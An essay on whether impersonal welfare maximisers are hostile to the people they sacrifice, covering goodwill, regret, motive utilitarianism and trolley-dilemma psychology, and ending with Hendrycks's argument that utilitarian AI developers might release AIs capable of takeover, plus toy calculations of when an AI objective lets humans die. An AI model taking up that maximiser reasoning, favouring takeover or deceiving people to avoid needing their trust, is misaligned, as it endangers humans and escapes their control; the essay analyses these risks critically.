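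In *Voices from another world* (2007), Caspar Hare criticises the view that only effects on actual people bear on whether an act is right. Suppose a couple could conceive a child whose life would be miserable. On that view, conceiving the child is wrong if they do it, because the child is then actual, but would have been permissible if they hadn't. Hare proposes that we can instead be concerned for whoever fills a certain role.

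Hare imagines a safety officer called Tess who gets drivers to wear seat belts. Fastening a belt takes a few seconds, so drivers set off slightly later and different people have accidents. Most of last year's victims would have had no accident without her rules. She made things worse for those particular people but better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be, because the injuries were less severe. Philosophers call concern for a particular person *de re* and concern for whoever fits a description *de dicto*. Tess's job plainly requires *de dicto* concern. His account of the woman who should wait three months before conceiving relies on the same sort of concern.

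Role-based concern can be satisfied by changing who fills the role, which is a serious weakness in a maximiser. David Boonin points out that Tess would not be doing her job if she steered accidents toward unusually healthy people, although accident victims would then be healthier afterwards. Nor should a new doctor accept only the healthiest applicants so that "her patients" do well. An agent that cared about "whoever is alive next century" could satisfy that concern in the same way, by replacing people. Hare's distinction explains how concern for possible people can be about people at all, but it does not rule out this kind of replacement.

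Once Ida is born, her parents' concern for "their child" becomes love for Ida in particular. Paula also acquires a desire for Ida's own sake, but on the total view it has the same strength as the impersonal desire it replaces. In an online discussion of *equal vs identical value* (2009), Chappell accepted that people may be replaceable without being mere receptacles. That describes Ida's position with Paula quite well, since Paula would grieve for her but might still replace her.

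### Regret that changes nothing

If Paula always does what Connie does, Dora may wonder whether Paula's regret matters. In *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, Lazar argues that the separateness of persons concerns how we ought to act, not the attitudes we hold. In his example, the manager of a nature reserve has to cull some kangaroos so that the rest don't starve. It would be callous to feel no ambivalence, yet Lazar thinks the cull is defensible because kangaroos lack the moral status of humans. On his view, someone can regret a loss and still treat the victim as a mere site where value occurs.

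In *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*, Chappell (2018) replies that a manager who regrets each death already gives the individual kangaroos some significance of their own. He also asks critics to explain what it is to value people separately, without defining it as accepting limits on what we may do to them, and then to show that anyone who values people this way must accept such limits.

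Lazar also doubts that regret distinguishes trade-offs within one life from trade-offs between lives. He got up at all hours to house-train his Labrador, and thinks the later benefit justified the hardship but did not cancel it. Chappell is less sure about such cases. If he had one painkiller and expected the same headache today and tomorrow, he thinks he should be indifferent about when to take it. But he grants that someone who gives up art to become a human rights lawyer may reasonably regret the creative life she lost, even if she chose well. Regret can therefore show that two goods are distinct without showing that they belong to different people.

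Lazar has a better argument than the one about kangaroos. He imagines two people, Gareth and Geraint, and says that valuing their welfare for its own sake is different from valuing *them*. Geraint affects Paula's decision only through what his welfare adds to the total. If people matter unconditionally, Lazar argues, they must have some protection against losing X units so that someone else can gain X + 1, and some freedom to do less than the best. In one example, two people are crossing a desert, and the thirstier one gives the last of the water to the other, who needs it less. A maximiser has to call this a mistake. Paula would see the gift as a loss of welfare, and the fact that it was the giver's choice to make would matter to her only through its effects on welfare.

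This is a real gap in Paula's concern for people, however much regret she feels. But Lazar concedes that his objection assumes an account of moral status that a utilitarian would reject. The objection also shows disrespect more than hostility. For example, a fond aunt who kept snatching the bottle back would be overbearing, but hardly her nephew's enemy.

We usually judge whether people's regret is sincere by whether they apologise, make amends and look harder for another way next time. Paula will do these things only when they raise total welfare, and in those cases Connie will do them too. It doesn't follow that Paula's regret is a pretence. Her desire for Dora's welfare already influences her decisions, since it stops her from taking 6 units from Dora to give Ed 5. When others would gain more than Dora loses, that desire is outweighed but remains as regret. If the regret then made Paula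 spare Dora, she would be counting Dora's welfare for more than Ed's.

Lazar may be right that regret can't make a sacrifice permissible, but Chappell can still be right that regret matters to whether someone is hostile, because hostility is at least partly an attitude. Being benevolent toward Dora means wanting her to fare better, other things equal, for her own sake. Paula wants this and Connie doesn't, but an agent's ranking of outcomes doesn't show which of them the agent resembles.

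### Indifference and ill will

An agent's ranking of outcomes doesn't reliably reveal ill will either. Suppose a third agent, Malcolm, has the same goodwill toward everyone as Paula, except that he also detests Dora and wants her to suffer for its own sake. But he once promised Dora's mother that he would look after Dora. If the detestation has a weight of −2 and the promise +2, they cancel out, and he ranks outcomes just as Connie and Paula do. When each agent takes 6 units from Dora, her loss is the same, but Paula is sorry, Connie feels nothing about Dora in particular, and Malcolm is secretly pleased.

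If Dora never learns what Malcolm and Connie feel, her welfare is the same whichever of them she meets. She could still reasonably object more to Malcolm, as most of us would rather not have people enjoy our losses, even in secret. Connie's indifference insults Dora in a different way, because Connie would accept anyone with the same welfare in her place. Some people would find that harder to forgive than Malcolm's grudge, which is at least about Dora.

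But ill will is clearly a worse sign of what might happen next. If Malcolm decided that the promise had lapsed, the weight he gives Dora's welfare would fall from 1 to −1, and he would give up other people's welfare to lower hers. Connie has no wish to lower Dora's welfare. She will harm Dora only when someone else gains more than Dora loses or, if the population can change, when total welfare rises for some other reason. If Dora could find a way for the others to gain as much without her loss, Connie would happily leave her alone.

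## The attitudes a maximiser would choose, and those people show

Connie, Paula and Malcolm make the same choices, but their attitudes could affect other people's happiness. Dora might enjoy Paula's company more than Connie's, and she would be miserable if she found out what Malcolm felt. A maximiser that could choose its own attitudes would therefore pick whichever produced the most welfare. These might include real affection for particular people, even if that affection made it worse at maximising.

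### Judging motives by their effects

*Motive Utilitarianism* (Robert Merrihew Adams, 1976) describes a theory on which one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. On this theory, the morally perfect person would have the most useful desires that human beings can have. Adams thinks the desire to maximise welfare would not come first among them, because people who are always trying to maximise happiness tend to produce less of it.

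His example is Jack, an art lover visiting Chartres cathedral for the first time. Jack planned to spend the morning there but stays all day, so he will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark and struggle to find a bed. He lingers over the carvings on the choir screen, though he enjoys them less than the rest and will soon forget them. He knows he would be happier on balance if he left, so by act-utilitarian standards he is acting wrongly. But if he had cared less about seeing everything and more about maximising utility, he would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral much less.

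Suppose the absorbed Jack gets 50 units of enjoyment and loses 5 by staying too long, which leaves him with 45. A more careful Jack, who kept checking whether each chapel was worth the time, would lose none, but he would get only 30. The absorbed Jack would do even better if he left at the right moment, but someone that absorbed doesn't want to leave.

An act utilitarian could reply that Jack's lingering at the choir screen is part of a larger right action. If he had once been too conscientious and had trained himself to be more carefree, the lingering might be a bad result of a right choice, like the broken leg of someone who jumps from a burning building. Adams answers that a person who has jumped cannot avoid hitting the ground, whereas Jack could walk away if he wanted to. The best motives can therefore lead to acts that are not the best available.

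Adams also compares Martha and Mary. Martha is dominated by the desire to maximise utility, and has tried and failed to develop other interests because they would make her and her friends happier. Mary has always had such interests. Martha has acted as well as she could, but Mary's motives have done more good, so the theory gives us a reason to say that Martha has lived less well. By this standard, the desire that defines an impersonal maximiser can be a fault.

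To reduce the conflict between acts and motives, Adams suggests that we have a duty to do something only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. Such a conscience would let Jack linger, but would object to shoplifting even when it did very little harm. Adams leaves open whether it would also object to thefts and lies that maximised utility. The answer matters to Dora, because an agent whose conscience ruled out harming people for small gains would not take 6 units from her for a net gain of a tenth of a unit.

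However, judging motives by their effects does not always favour kindness. Adams observes that an industrialist's greed or a general's bloodthirstiness may sometimes, even predictably, have better consequences than kinder motives would. He still thinks they are worse motives, and he doubts that any purely utilitarian theory of motives is correct. A maximiser choosing its attitudes by their effects would have to disagree with him, and would want to hate Dora if hating her somehow raised total welfare.

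### Affection with a condition

*The Alienation Objection* adapts a case from the philosopher Michael Stocker to show how cold purely utilitarian motives can be. Someone visits a friend in hospital, and the friend thanks him for his concern. The visitor replies that concern played no part in his decision. The soup kitchen already had enough staff, so he calculated that he could do more good at the bedside.

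In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton answers with the sophisticated consequentialist, who tries to lead a life with good consequences but does not always think in terms of consequences. His example is Juan, whose wife Linda lives in another city and seems depressed. Juan could spend his money on an extra trip to see her or give it to a charity that would dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Giving the money away might do more good, but people who can love as Juan loves Linda may do more good over a lifetime than people who can't. Juan therefore visits her without abandoning his principles, though he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

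Stocker would say that Juan's motives don't match his theory. *The Alienation Objection* acknowledges that direct concern seems a more fitting reason to visit a friend in hospital, as well as a more useful one. Paula avoids the mismatch because she has a separate desire for each person's welfare, but she would send the money to the village. Juan's love protects Linda because it is stronger than an impartial theory would warrant.

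It would be strange to call Juan hostile to Linda. He wants her to do well for her own sake, and when he boards the plane, he puts her ahead of people who would gain more. He is only conditionally willing to go on being such a person, but most love has conditions. Few people would go on loving a partner who turned out to be a murderer. Juan's condition is more troubling because it concerns the welfare of strangers, over which Linda has no control.

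R. M. Hare defended a related view in *Moral Thinking* (1981), where he distinguished two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles such as keeping promises and not harming others, and feel guilty if they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose these principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare thought we should do most of our moral thinking at the intuitive level, because we are usually too rushed, too ignorant or too biased to reason well at the critical level.

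Someone can follow useful rules without changing what they ultimately want. *The Alienation Objection* distinguishes ordinary multi-level utilitarians, who change their strategy, from sophisticated ones, who acquire new basic desires. Connie could adopt a strict rule against killing Dora and still care only about total welfare, but if she became like Juan, she would care about Dora too.

### Without human limits

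Firm principles suit fallible people because an occasional mistake can outweigh many correct judgements. Suppose a man harms someone whenever he calculates that this will raise total welfare by 1 unit. He is right nine times out of ten, but the tenth time he has overlooked something and total welfare falls by 20 units. Ten such acts lower total welfare by 11 units, so he would do more good by refusing to harm people at all.

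Human errors also tend to be systematic. Caviola and Greene note in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that people favour themselves, their relatives and their compatriots, and that saving 1,000 lives feels about the same as saving ten. They conclude that a wise utilitarian will develop rules and virtues that a person can sustain and that come close to the utilitarian ideal. They regard constraints on causing harm as essential safeguards in real life. Trust matters too, because people who fear being sacrificed have good reason not to cooperate.

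Much of this case does not apply to an agent without human limits. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who would not need the intuitive level. An agent that never miscalculated would gain 10 units from ten harmful acts like those above, whereas the man lost 11.

Adams's argument also depends on motives being hard to change. If Jack could lose interest when he reached the choir screen and recover it at the next window, he would have all 50 units. The most useful motives would then adjust to each situation, and an agent with them would rarely fail to maximise. If Juan could adjust his love in the same way, Linda could count on it only until someone else needed the money more.

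Trust could still matter to a flawless agent if other people could tell what it would do. Suppose Dora will join a project worth 10 units of welfare only if the agent is incapable of sacrificing her, and sacrificing her would gain only 2. The agent should then make itself incapable of sacrificing her. But it would only need to refuse reliably, not to feel affection for her, and it would not need even to refuse if it could deceive her or manage without her help.

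A better reason for affection is that being loved may be part of a good life, as some theories of welfare imply. If so, even a perfect imitation of love would be worth less to Dora than real love. A flawless maximiser would then have a reason to become like Paula, and doing so would sacrifice no welfare, because Paula makes the same choices as Connie. It would have much less reason to become like Juan, whose affection changes what he does. Goodwill therefore fits a flawless maximiser quite well, but it would not make Dora much safer.

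### Who would push the stranger?

Since nobody can choose their attitudes so freely, psychologists have studied the attitudes already held by people who make apparently utilitarian judgements. Most of their experiments use sacrificial dilemmas. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless you push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. As many as 90 per cent of people say they would not push him.

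Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, gave 14 such dilemmas to 208 undergraduates, who also filled in three personality questionnaires. Willingness to sacrifice one person to save several correlated with psychopathic traits such as callousness and low empathy (0.38), with Machiavellianism, or being cynical and manipulative (0.35), and with finding life meaningless (0.21). The first two links held when the researchers controlled for gender, the wish to look good and the other two traits. But psychopathic traits account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and the questionnaire could not show that any student was clinically a psychopath.

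The choice of dilemmas may have affected these results. In nine of the 14, the participant would be among the people saved, for example by throwing an injured passenger out of a sinking lifeboat. The correlation with psychopathic traits averages about 0.27 across those nine and about 0.15 across the other five, where only strangers would benefit. Five dilemmas are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern suggests that self-interest explains part of the link, and a maximiser would give its own survival no extra weight.

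Bartels and Pizarro also mention several earlier studies that found no reliable link among psychiatric patients or criminal offenders. They suggest that these participants may have tried to answer as they thought an average person would. It is equally possible that the link is weaker than it appeared in the student sample.

Bartels and Pizarro deny that the correlations prove utilitarianism is a callous theory. They say that the character of a theory's supporters can't determine whether the theory is right, and that most supporters of utilitarianism probably don't have these traits. In their example, a man who likes the thought of pushing someone to his death, whether or not it saves any lives, gives the utilitarian answer without being a utilitarian. They object to treating that answer as the mark of good moral judgement. Paytas (2014) responded to them on behalf of utilitarians in *Sometimes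 Psychopaths get it Right*.

For the same reason, the correlations cannot support premise 3 of the argument for hostility, which says that preferring an outcome is enough to make someone hostile to those who lose by it. The correlations concern the motives of people who prefer the sacrifice, and those motives can vary widely. The callous students may mind less about the stranger's death, whereas an impersonal maximiser would count that death in full and would refuse to push if pushing gained nothing.

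### Testing for concern

If people approve of sacrifice out of concern for the greater good, they should show that concern elsewhere. Kahane, Everett and colleagues tested this in four online studies of Americans, reported in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015). In the table, a positive correlation means that people who approved more of sacrifice tended to score higher on the trait or measure.

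| Participants | Correlation with psychopathic traits | Other measure and its correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 194 | 0.29 | Leniency toward dishonesty at work: 0.25 |
| 283 | 0.22 | Amount given to charity from an imagined $100 bonus: −0.12 |
| 190 | None found | Belief in duties to the distant poor and future generations: none found |
| 232 | 0.32 | Putting the greater good before oneself, family or country: none found |

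In the study of 283 people, psychopathic traits correlated with saying that one would really carry out the sacrifice, at 0.28 when only others would benefit and 0.41 when the participant would benefit too. This fits the pattern in the students' answers. When the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits, approving of sacrifice was no longer significantly linked to giving less to charity, but it wasn't significantly linked to giving more either.

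One of the four studies, however, did not find the link with psychopathic traits. The last study gave participants up to a dollar of real money to keep or donate, and the amount they donated was unrelated to any of their moral judgements or to psychopathy. Since 41 per cent donated nothing, the test may have been too crude to detect a relationship.

One explanation, given in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, is that pushing the stranger requires rejecting a rule against killing, which both egoists and utilitarians do. Utilitarians differ from egoists in being impartial, whereas many people who approve of sacrifice give different answers depending on whether the victims are foreigners or compatriots, strangers or relatives.

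Paul Conway, Joshua Greene and colleagues disagreed in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018). They presented each dilemma in two versions, one where the harm prevents something much worse and one where it achieves too little to justify it. Someone who doesn't mind harming people will accept the harm in both versions, while someone who cares about the consequences will accept it only in the first. In a standard analysis, they found many of the same correlations as Kahane and colleagues. But when they used the two versions to separate these motives, they found that antisocial traits were linked to a weaker aversion to causing harm, not to greater interest in good consequences.

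The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both accept that people can reach the same answer in more than one way. Caviola and Greene report an unusual willingness to push the stranger both in patients with damage to a part of the brain that brings emotion into decisions and in people who do well on puzzles where the obvious answer is wrong.

### Two kinds of utilitarian tendency

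In March 2017, disability activists prevented Peter Singer from speaking by video link to a student club devoted to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charitable giving. Singer's argument for giving generously to charity had inspired the club, but the activists were protesting against his view that it can be right to kill severely disabled babies. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, use the episode to introduce two ways in which utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality. It demands much more concern for strangers, which they call impartial beneficence, and permits much more harm to innocent people for the sake of others, which they call instrumental harm.

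To measure the two separately, they developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. They collected 94 statements, revised them with the help of 11 moral philosophers, and asked 960 people online how far they agreed with the 77 that remained. Statistical analysis of the answers left nine statements in two groups. Five are about impartial beneficence, for example that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four are about instrumental harm, for example that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Researchers have since given the scale to language models as well as people.

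The researchers then tested the scale on another 282 people. Agreement with an explicit statement of utilitarianism correlated at 0.37 with impartial beneficence but only 0.16 with instrumental harm. Fifty participants scored above the midpoint on both parts and 118 scored below it on both, while 67 were high on beneficence and low on harm. People with more empathic concern tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, and only instrumental harm was associated with psychopathic traits.

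People who scored high on impartial beneficence were somewhat more likely to approve of sacrifice in dilemmas like the footbridge, with a correlation of 0.21. This does not fit well with the 2015 studies. The correlation for instrumental harm was 0.32, which was not significantly stronger. Concern for strangers may therefore lead some people to approve of the sacrifice.

Among moral philosophers, the two parts of the scale were closely associated, as one would expect of people who have considered the whole theory, since anyone who accepts it is committed to both. An impersonal maximiser is also committed to both, so people who are willing to harm others but show little concern for strangers are a poor guide to the maximiser's attitudes.

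However, the scale could score some thoughtful utilitarians too low. One statement says that people should not favour the well-being of those close to them. Juan might disagree because he thinks the world goes better if people love their own families most. Quillette's *Utilitarianism's Missing Dimensions* objects that utilitarians overlook how much of human well-being consists in such partial love. The criticism is fair against anyone who dismisses partial love as a mistake, but a maximiser has good reason to count the happiness it brings.

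### Whom people trust

The case for goodwill among fallible people relied partly on trust, and psychologists have tested whether people trust others less for approving of sacrifice. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016), Everett, Pizarro and Crockett report five studies of how people see those who accept or refuse such sacrifices. Participants saw those who refused as more moral and more trustworthy, and trusted them more in economic games.

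Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, accept that earlier studies consistently pointed this way, but object that those studies used a narrow set of dilemmas and did not test whether details such as the victim's death made a difference. In their own research, participants' moral preferences mattered more than the details of the dilemma. Participants trusted people who would make the same choice as they would about whether to accept or refuse the sacrifice.

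If that is right, a maximiser living among people would still lose by being open about its willingness to sacrifice someone in cases like the footbridge, because most people reject that sacrifice. It would lose much less in a community of utilitarians.

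## What this implies for the values of AI systems

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the companies building AI are close to being a community of utilitarians, and that this endangers everyone else. He objects to the total view, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare. If AIs become sentient, multiply easily and get more pleasure than we do from each watt of power, total welfare will be greatest if they have all the resources, even if humans die out as a result.

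Hendrycks worries about the risks utilitarians would take, and does not accuse them of wanting anyone dead. Suppose voters decide that humans should stay in control of society. A utilitarian at an AI company might see this as "lock-in", a lasting loss of the much greater welfare that AIs could enjoy, and release utilitarian AIs capable of taking over. If a future under human control would contain 100 units of welfare and a future under these AIs 1,000, a maximiser would favour the takeover as long as the chance of it leaving no welfare at all was below 90 per cent. Most people would reasonably regard this willingness as a threat, even though it involves no ill will.

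### What people at AI companies believe

How serious this danger is depends partly on how many people at these companies hold the view. The AI Frontiers essay attributes a utilitarian outlook to "a large fraction" of people in AI development, but cites no survey. Its only percentages are informal estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. He thinks about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AIs will be morally superior to us and the universe will be better for it, and about 5 per cent because they believe AIs will be fitter to survive. Even if his guesses are accurate, many of the 10 per cent may not be utilitarians, because believing that AIs will be morally superior is different from believing that they will be happier.

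Hendrycks also points to friendships and marriages between people at the AI company Anthropic and founders of effective altruism. These ties are weak evidence of what anyone believes. MacAskill, one of those founders, tells Mounk in the interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that people sometimes confuse the movement with more controversial ideas such as utilitarianism. He has an interest in keeping the two apart, but someone can look for the most effective charity without thinking that only total welfare matters.

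Some of Anthropic's staff are openly afraid of human extinction. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, as saying the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks warns of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Someone who wanted only to maximise overall welfare could also fear extinction, if they expected the surviving AIs to have little welfare.

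Hendrycks's case is stronger when he cites what people have argued in public. The utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein has proposed handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though he was comparing AIs with a single human ruler, not a democracy. Giving up control is very different from dying out, but people who had given it up would depend on the AIs' goodwill.

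In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion among effective altruists, one commenter complains that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because he dislikes its implications. The commenter notes that slave owners also disliked the implication that they should free their slaves. The commenter is right that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a theory. However, Hendrycks also argues that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future on a theory most people reject, and this political objection would be good even if the theory were true.

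Others deny that the conclusion follows. A utilitarian might want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs may be incapable of welfare, may suffer, or may fail to build a flourishing future. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its designers did not intend, would not maximise anyone's welfare, so even somebody who wanted happy AIs to replace humans would have to solve the alignment problem first. These are good reasons for caution at present, but they rest on facts about AIs that could change.

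### Would a maximiser want to delay AI?

One utilitarian argument for slowing down AI is that the future could contain so much welfare that a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of it, whereas an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of it. Even a small reduction in risk would therefore justify a long delay.

This reasoning works well for an asteroid, which might leave nobody behind, but an AI takeover could leave a civilisation of AIs. According to the AI Frontiers essay, Nick Bostrom's former research institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to all intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. If humanity died out and blissful AIs spread across the galaxies, only the second kind of disaster would have happened.

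Suppose a future run by humans is worth 1, and a future after an AI takeover is worth *v*. Lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point then improves the expected outcome by 0.01 × (1 − *v*). If the AIs feel nothing, *v* is 0 and the takeover is as bad as human extinction from an asteroid. If *v* is 1, this calculation gives a maximiser no reason to prevent the takeover. If *v* is equally likely to be 0 or 3, its expected value is 1.5, and a maximiser would welcome the takeover. The case for delay therefore needs an argument that AIs would create less welfare than humans, and the size of the future doesn't show that they would.

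People alive today have a different interest in whether AI is delayed. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, saving 80 million of the world's eight billion people in expectation. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented a fifth of those deaths through better medicine without the delay, 120 million more people would die over the ten years. On these invented figures, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than 1.5 percentage points to benefit existing people as a group, and the old would have more reason to hurry than the young.

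Neither calculation gives any weight to the survival of humanity as such. Anyone who thinks humanity's survival matters in itself needs a further value, and some people openly hold one. The online essay *why i am not a successionist* grants that utilitarianism implies we should accept replacement by an AI that successfully maximised value. It still opposes replacement, out of a preference for one's own kind, which it compares to preferring one's own family to similar strangers.

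### Ten humans and a thousand units

The choice of objective makes a large difference even in a simple case. Suppose an AI controls 1,000 units of a resource. There are ten humans, each of whom needs 1 unit to survive, has a welfare of 10, and gains nothing from further units. The AI could also use the resource to run digital minds, each of which needs 1 unit and has a welfare of 50.

If the digital minds get everything, total welfare is 50,000. If the AI keeps the humans alive, they have 100 units of welfare and 990 digital minds have 49,500, for a total of 49,600. Keeping the humans alive therefore reduces total welfare by 400 units, or 0.8 per cent. If the AI has only 20 units of the resource, total welfare is 1,000 without the humans and 600 with them. The reduction is again 400 units, but it is now 40 per cent of the maximum.

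An impersonal maximiser with the total view lets the humans die in both cases, even where sparing them would reduce total welfare by only 0.8 per cent. Each human's unit of the resource produces 10 units of welfare and could produce 50 elsewhere, so moving it adds 40, no matter how much of the resource the AI already has.

An agent that is satisfied with 99 per cent of the maximum is not a maximiser. It could keep all ten humans alive if it had at least 800 units of the resource, five if it had 400, and none if it had 20. But it may still let everyone die, since 100 per cent of the maximum also satisfies it, so it would need another reason to keep the humans alive.

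A designer could instead tell the AI to maximise the sum after guaranteeing each existing person 1 unit of the resource. The ten humans would then survive in both cases, and the AI would give the digital minds the remaining 990 units in one case and 10 in the other. Of the objectives considered so far, this one protects the humans most reliably, but the designer has to decide whether the guarantee also covers digital minds once they exist. If it does, and the supply later falls from 1,000 units to 995, five individuals must go without, and an AI that chose them by maximising the sum would pick five humans.

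An AI with a person-affecting objective counts only the welfare of those who exist. If the digital minds do not exist yet, the AI keeps the humans alive and has no reason to create digital minds or to avoid creating them. If the digital minds already exist and can use more of the resource, the AI adds up everyone's welfare and lets the humans starve, as the pure maximiser would.

An AI that kept updating its list of who exists could reach the same result in two steps. It could create 990 digital minds, an act it regards as neutral, and then find that they would benefit more than the humans from the humans' 10 units. If it foresaw this, it would have a reason not to create them, since only the humans count at the start. Its designer could fix the list permanently, but then the AI would give no weight to the humans' future children.

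### Caring by connection

Hendrycks wants AIs to care about individuals in proportion to how closely those individuals are connected to the AI. In *Eigenism* (2026), Hendrycks proposes that an agent should maximise the sum of *c* × *w* over all individuals, where *w* is an individual's welfare and *c* is that individual's connectedness to the agent. Egoism is the special case in which *c* is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else. In utilitarianism, *c* is the same for everyone.

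Connectedness depends on what Hendrycks calls the agent's pattern, which includes its memories, relationships, values and projects. He compares the pattern to a mosaic. All the individuals who carry a tile share the credit for it equally. Suppose the pattern has ten equally important tiles. If one is a memory that only the agent and Dora share, Dora gets half a tile, which adds 0.05 to her connectedness. If another is knowledge of English, which a billion individuals share, she gets a billionth of a tile. The rule for dividing credit comes from Lloyd Shapley's work on how to reward people who contribute to a joint result.

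This is meant to prevent replacement, because a vast crowd of similar newcomers must share a fixed amount of credit. Hendrycks applies the idea to public officials as well as individuals. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human pleasure. A utilitarian mayor would sell them if the bliss exceeded the citizens' loss. Hendrycks thinks the sale would betray the office, which exists to look after the community's pattern and the people who carry it.

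To test this, suppose an AI acts for the community of ten humans. The digital minds carry only the fifth of the community's pattern that consists of general knowledge, such as language. Each human carries that fifth plus another 8 per cent of the pattern that nobody else has.

- With 1,000 units of the resource, keeping the humans scores about 17.9 on Hendrycks's formula, while running only digital minds scores 10.
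- With 20 units, keeping the humans scores 14, while running only digital minds again scores 10.

The AI therefore keeps all ten humans in both cases. But with 20 units, it would let them die if each digital mind had a welfare above 90. With 1,000 units, that threshold rises to 4,010. The humans are safer in the richer world, which is not true under a pure sum.

The problem looks worse if one digital mind can use all the resources, as a super-beneficiary might. Dividing credit penalises large numbers of similar minds, but not a single mind with enormous welfare. Suppose one mind gains 50 in welfare from each unit of resources and again carries a fifth of the pattern. If the humans die, nobody else shares the credit for that fifth. With 1,000 units, the AI scores 0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000 if the humans die and about 910 if it keeps them alive. With 20 units, the scores are 200 and about 19, respectively.

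Hendrycks could reply that general knowledge should not count, and he does say that stable value systems will filter out traits that everyone shares. The mind would then have no connection to the community, like his supercomputer in Chicago. But general knowledge and common biology are also most of what connects us to strangers, so excluding them would mean that strangers hardly count either.

In an appendix to his paper, Hendrycks proposes extra protection for people who are irreplaceable. The AI would replace such a person's welfare, *w*, with its natural logarithm. As *w* falls toward zero, which represents death, the logarithm falls toward minus infinity, so no finite gain to others can make up for the loss. To include lives with negative welfare, however, he then changes the formula to the logarithm of *w* + 1, which is zero when *w* is zero. If an irreplaceable person's welfare falls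 from 10 to 0, the loss now counts as only about 2.4, while the same fall counts as 10 for an easily replaceable person. The change removes the absolute protection and leaves irreplaceable people with less protection than others. Hendrycks treats the appendix as an optional refinement, so a better formula might fix this without affecting the main theory.

### An AI that loves Dora

An AI that served one person for years would have a very different pattern from one that acted for a whole community. Hendrycks thinks that a model that treats hundreds of millions of users the same way is close to none of them and would lose nothing of itself by destroying any of them. He therefore recommends "identity engineering", giving each AI a long, private history with particular people. He suggests that such an AI would protect those people for the same reason it protects itself.

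Suppose the AI with 1,000 units is Dora's companion, while the other nine humans and the digital minds are strangers to it. It keeps Dora alive because it gives her welfare a large weight. It weights the strangers equally, but a digital mind gains five times as much from each unit as a human does, so the AI gives the other nine humans nothing. It would make the same choice with only 20 units.

| Objective | With 1,000 units | With 20 units |
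|---|---|---|
| Pure sum | No humans survive | No humans survive |
| Sum with a guaranteed minimum | Ten survive | Ten survive |
| Person-affecting, digital minds do not exist yet | Ten survive | Ten survive |
| Person-affecting, digital minds exist already | No humans survive | No humans survive |
| Eigenism, AI acts for the community, many digital minds | Ten survive | Ten survive |
| Eigenism, AI acts for the community, one giant mind | No humans survive | No humans survive |
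| Eigenism, AI is Dora's companion | Dora survives | Dora survives |

If the digital minds were the companion AI's relatives and shared memories with it, the AI would have even less reason to spare the nine. The nine might be safer if Dora would miss them, because the AI gives her grief a large weight. Hendrycks also expects different people's companion AIs to unite against anyone who attacked humanity, since each would have someone to defend. That would help Ed if he had a companion AI too, but a person without one would depend on the other nine.

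### What strangers are worth

Hendrycks estimates the weights a representative person would give to others. He bases them on things like shared conversations and household life, and scales them so that the weights of all existing individuals add up to 1.

| | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| An only child | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| A companion AI, if sentient | 0.070 | 0.070 |
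| The family dog | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 7.8 billion foreign strangers | 0.00000000000063 | 0.0049 |

The dog therefore has more than three-quarters of the weight of all foreign strangers combined. One commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* calls this result repugnant. On the same figures, a gain of 1 unit for oneself would outweigh a loss of 100 units for every one of those 7.8 billion people. Hendrycks says the estimates are illustrative, but even if the strangers' weights were a hundred times greater, 1 unit for oneself would still outweigh 1 unit for every one of them combined.

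In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Adelstein objects that the theory gives a person's own welfare about 360 billion times as much weight as a foreign stranger's. The weights in the table imply an even larger ratio, about 900 billion. He does not believe his enjoyment of one meal matters more than feeding everyone in India. He also thinks similarity is the wrong thing to care about. If two people differ only in their favourite colour, the theory implies that we should care more about the one who shares ours, and Adelstein sees no reason to do so.

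Hendrycks has a partial answer, since most of the weight in his estimates comes from shared history and very little from traits such as race. He also gives separate reasons for not harming strangers. People who harm others attract blame, and AIs that discard weaker partners lose the trust of other AIs. Future civilisations may also be able to work out how we behaved and use that to decide whether to revive us, so he advises acting as though somebody will eventually find out.

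These reasons could restrain an AI that needed partners or feared a later judgement. They are much weaker for an AI that expected to stay in power and leave no witnesses, and a maximiser's tactical reasons for restraint no longer apply in that situation either. But the maximiser still gives a stranger's death full weight, while the Eigenist agent gives it almost none.

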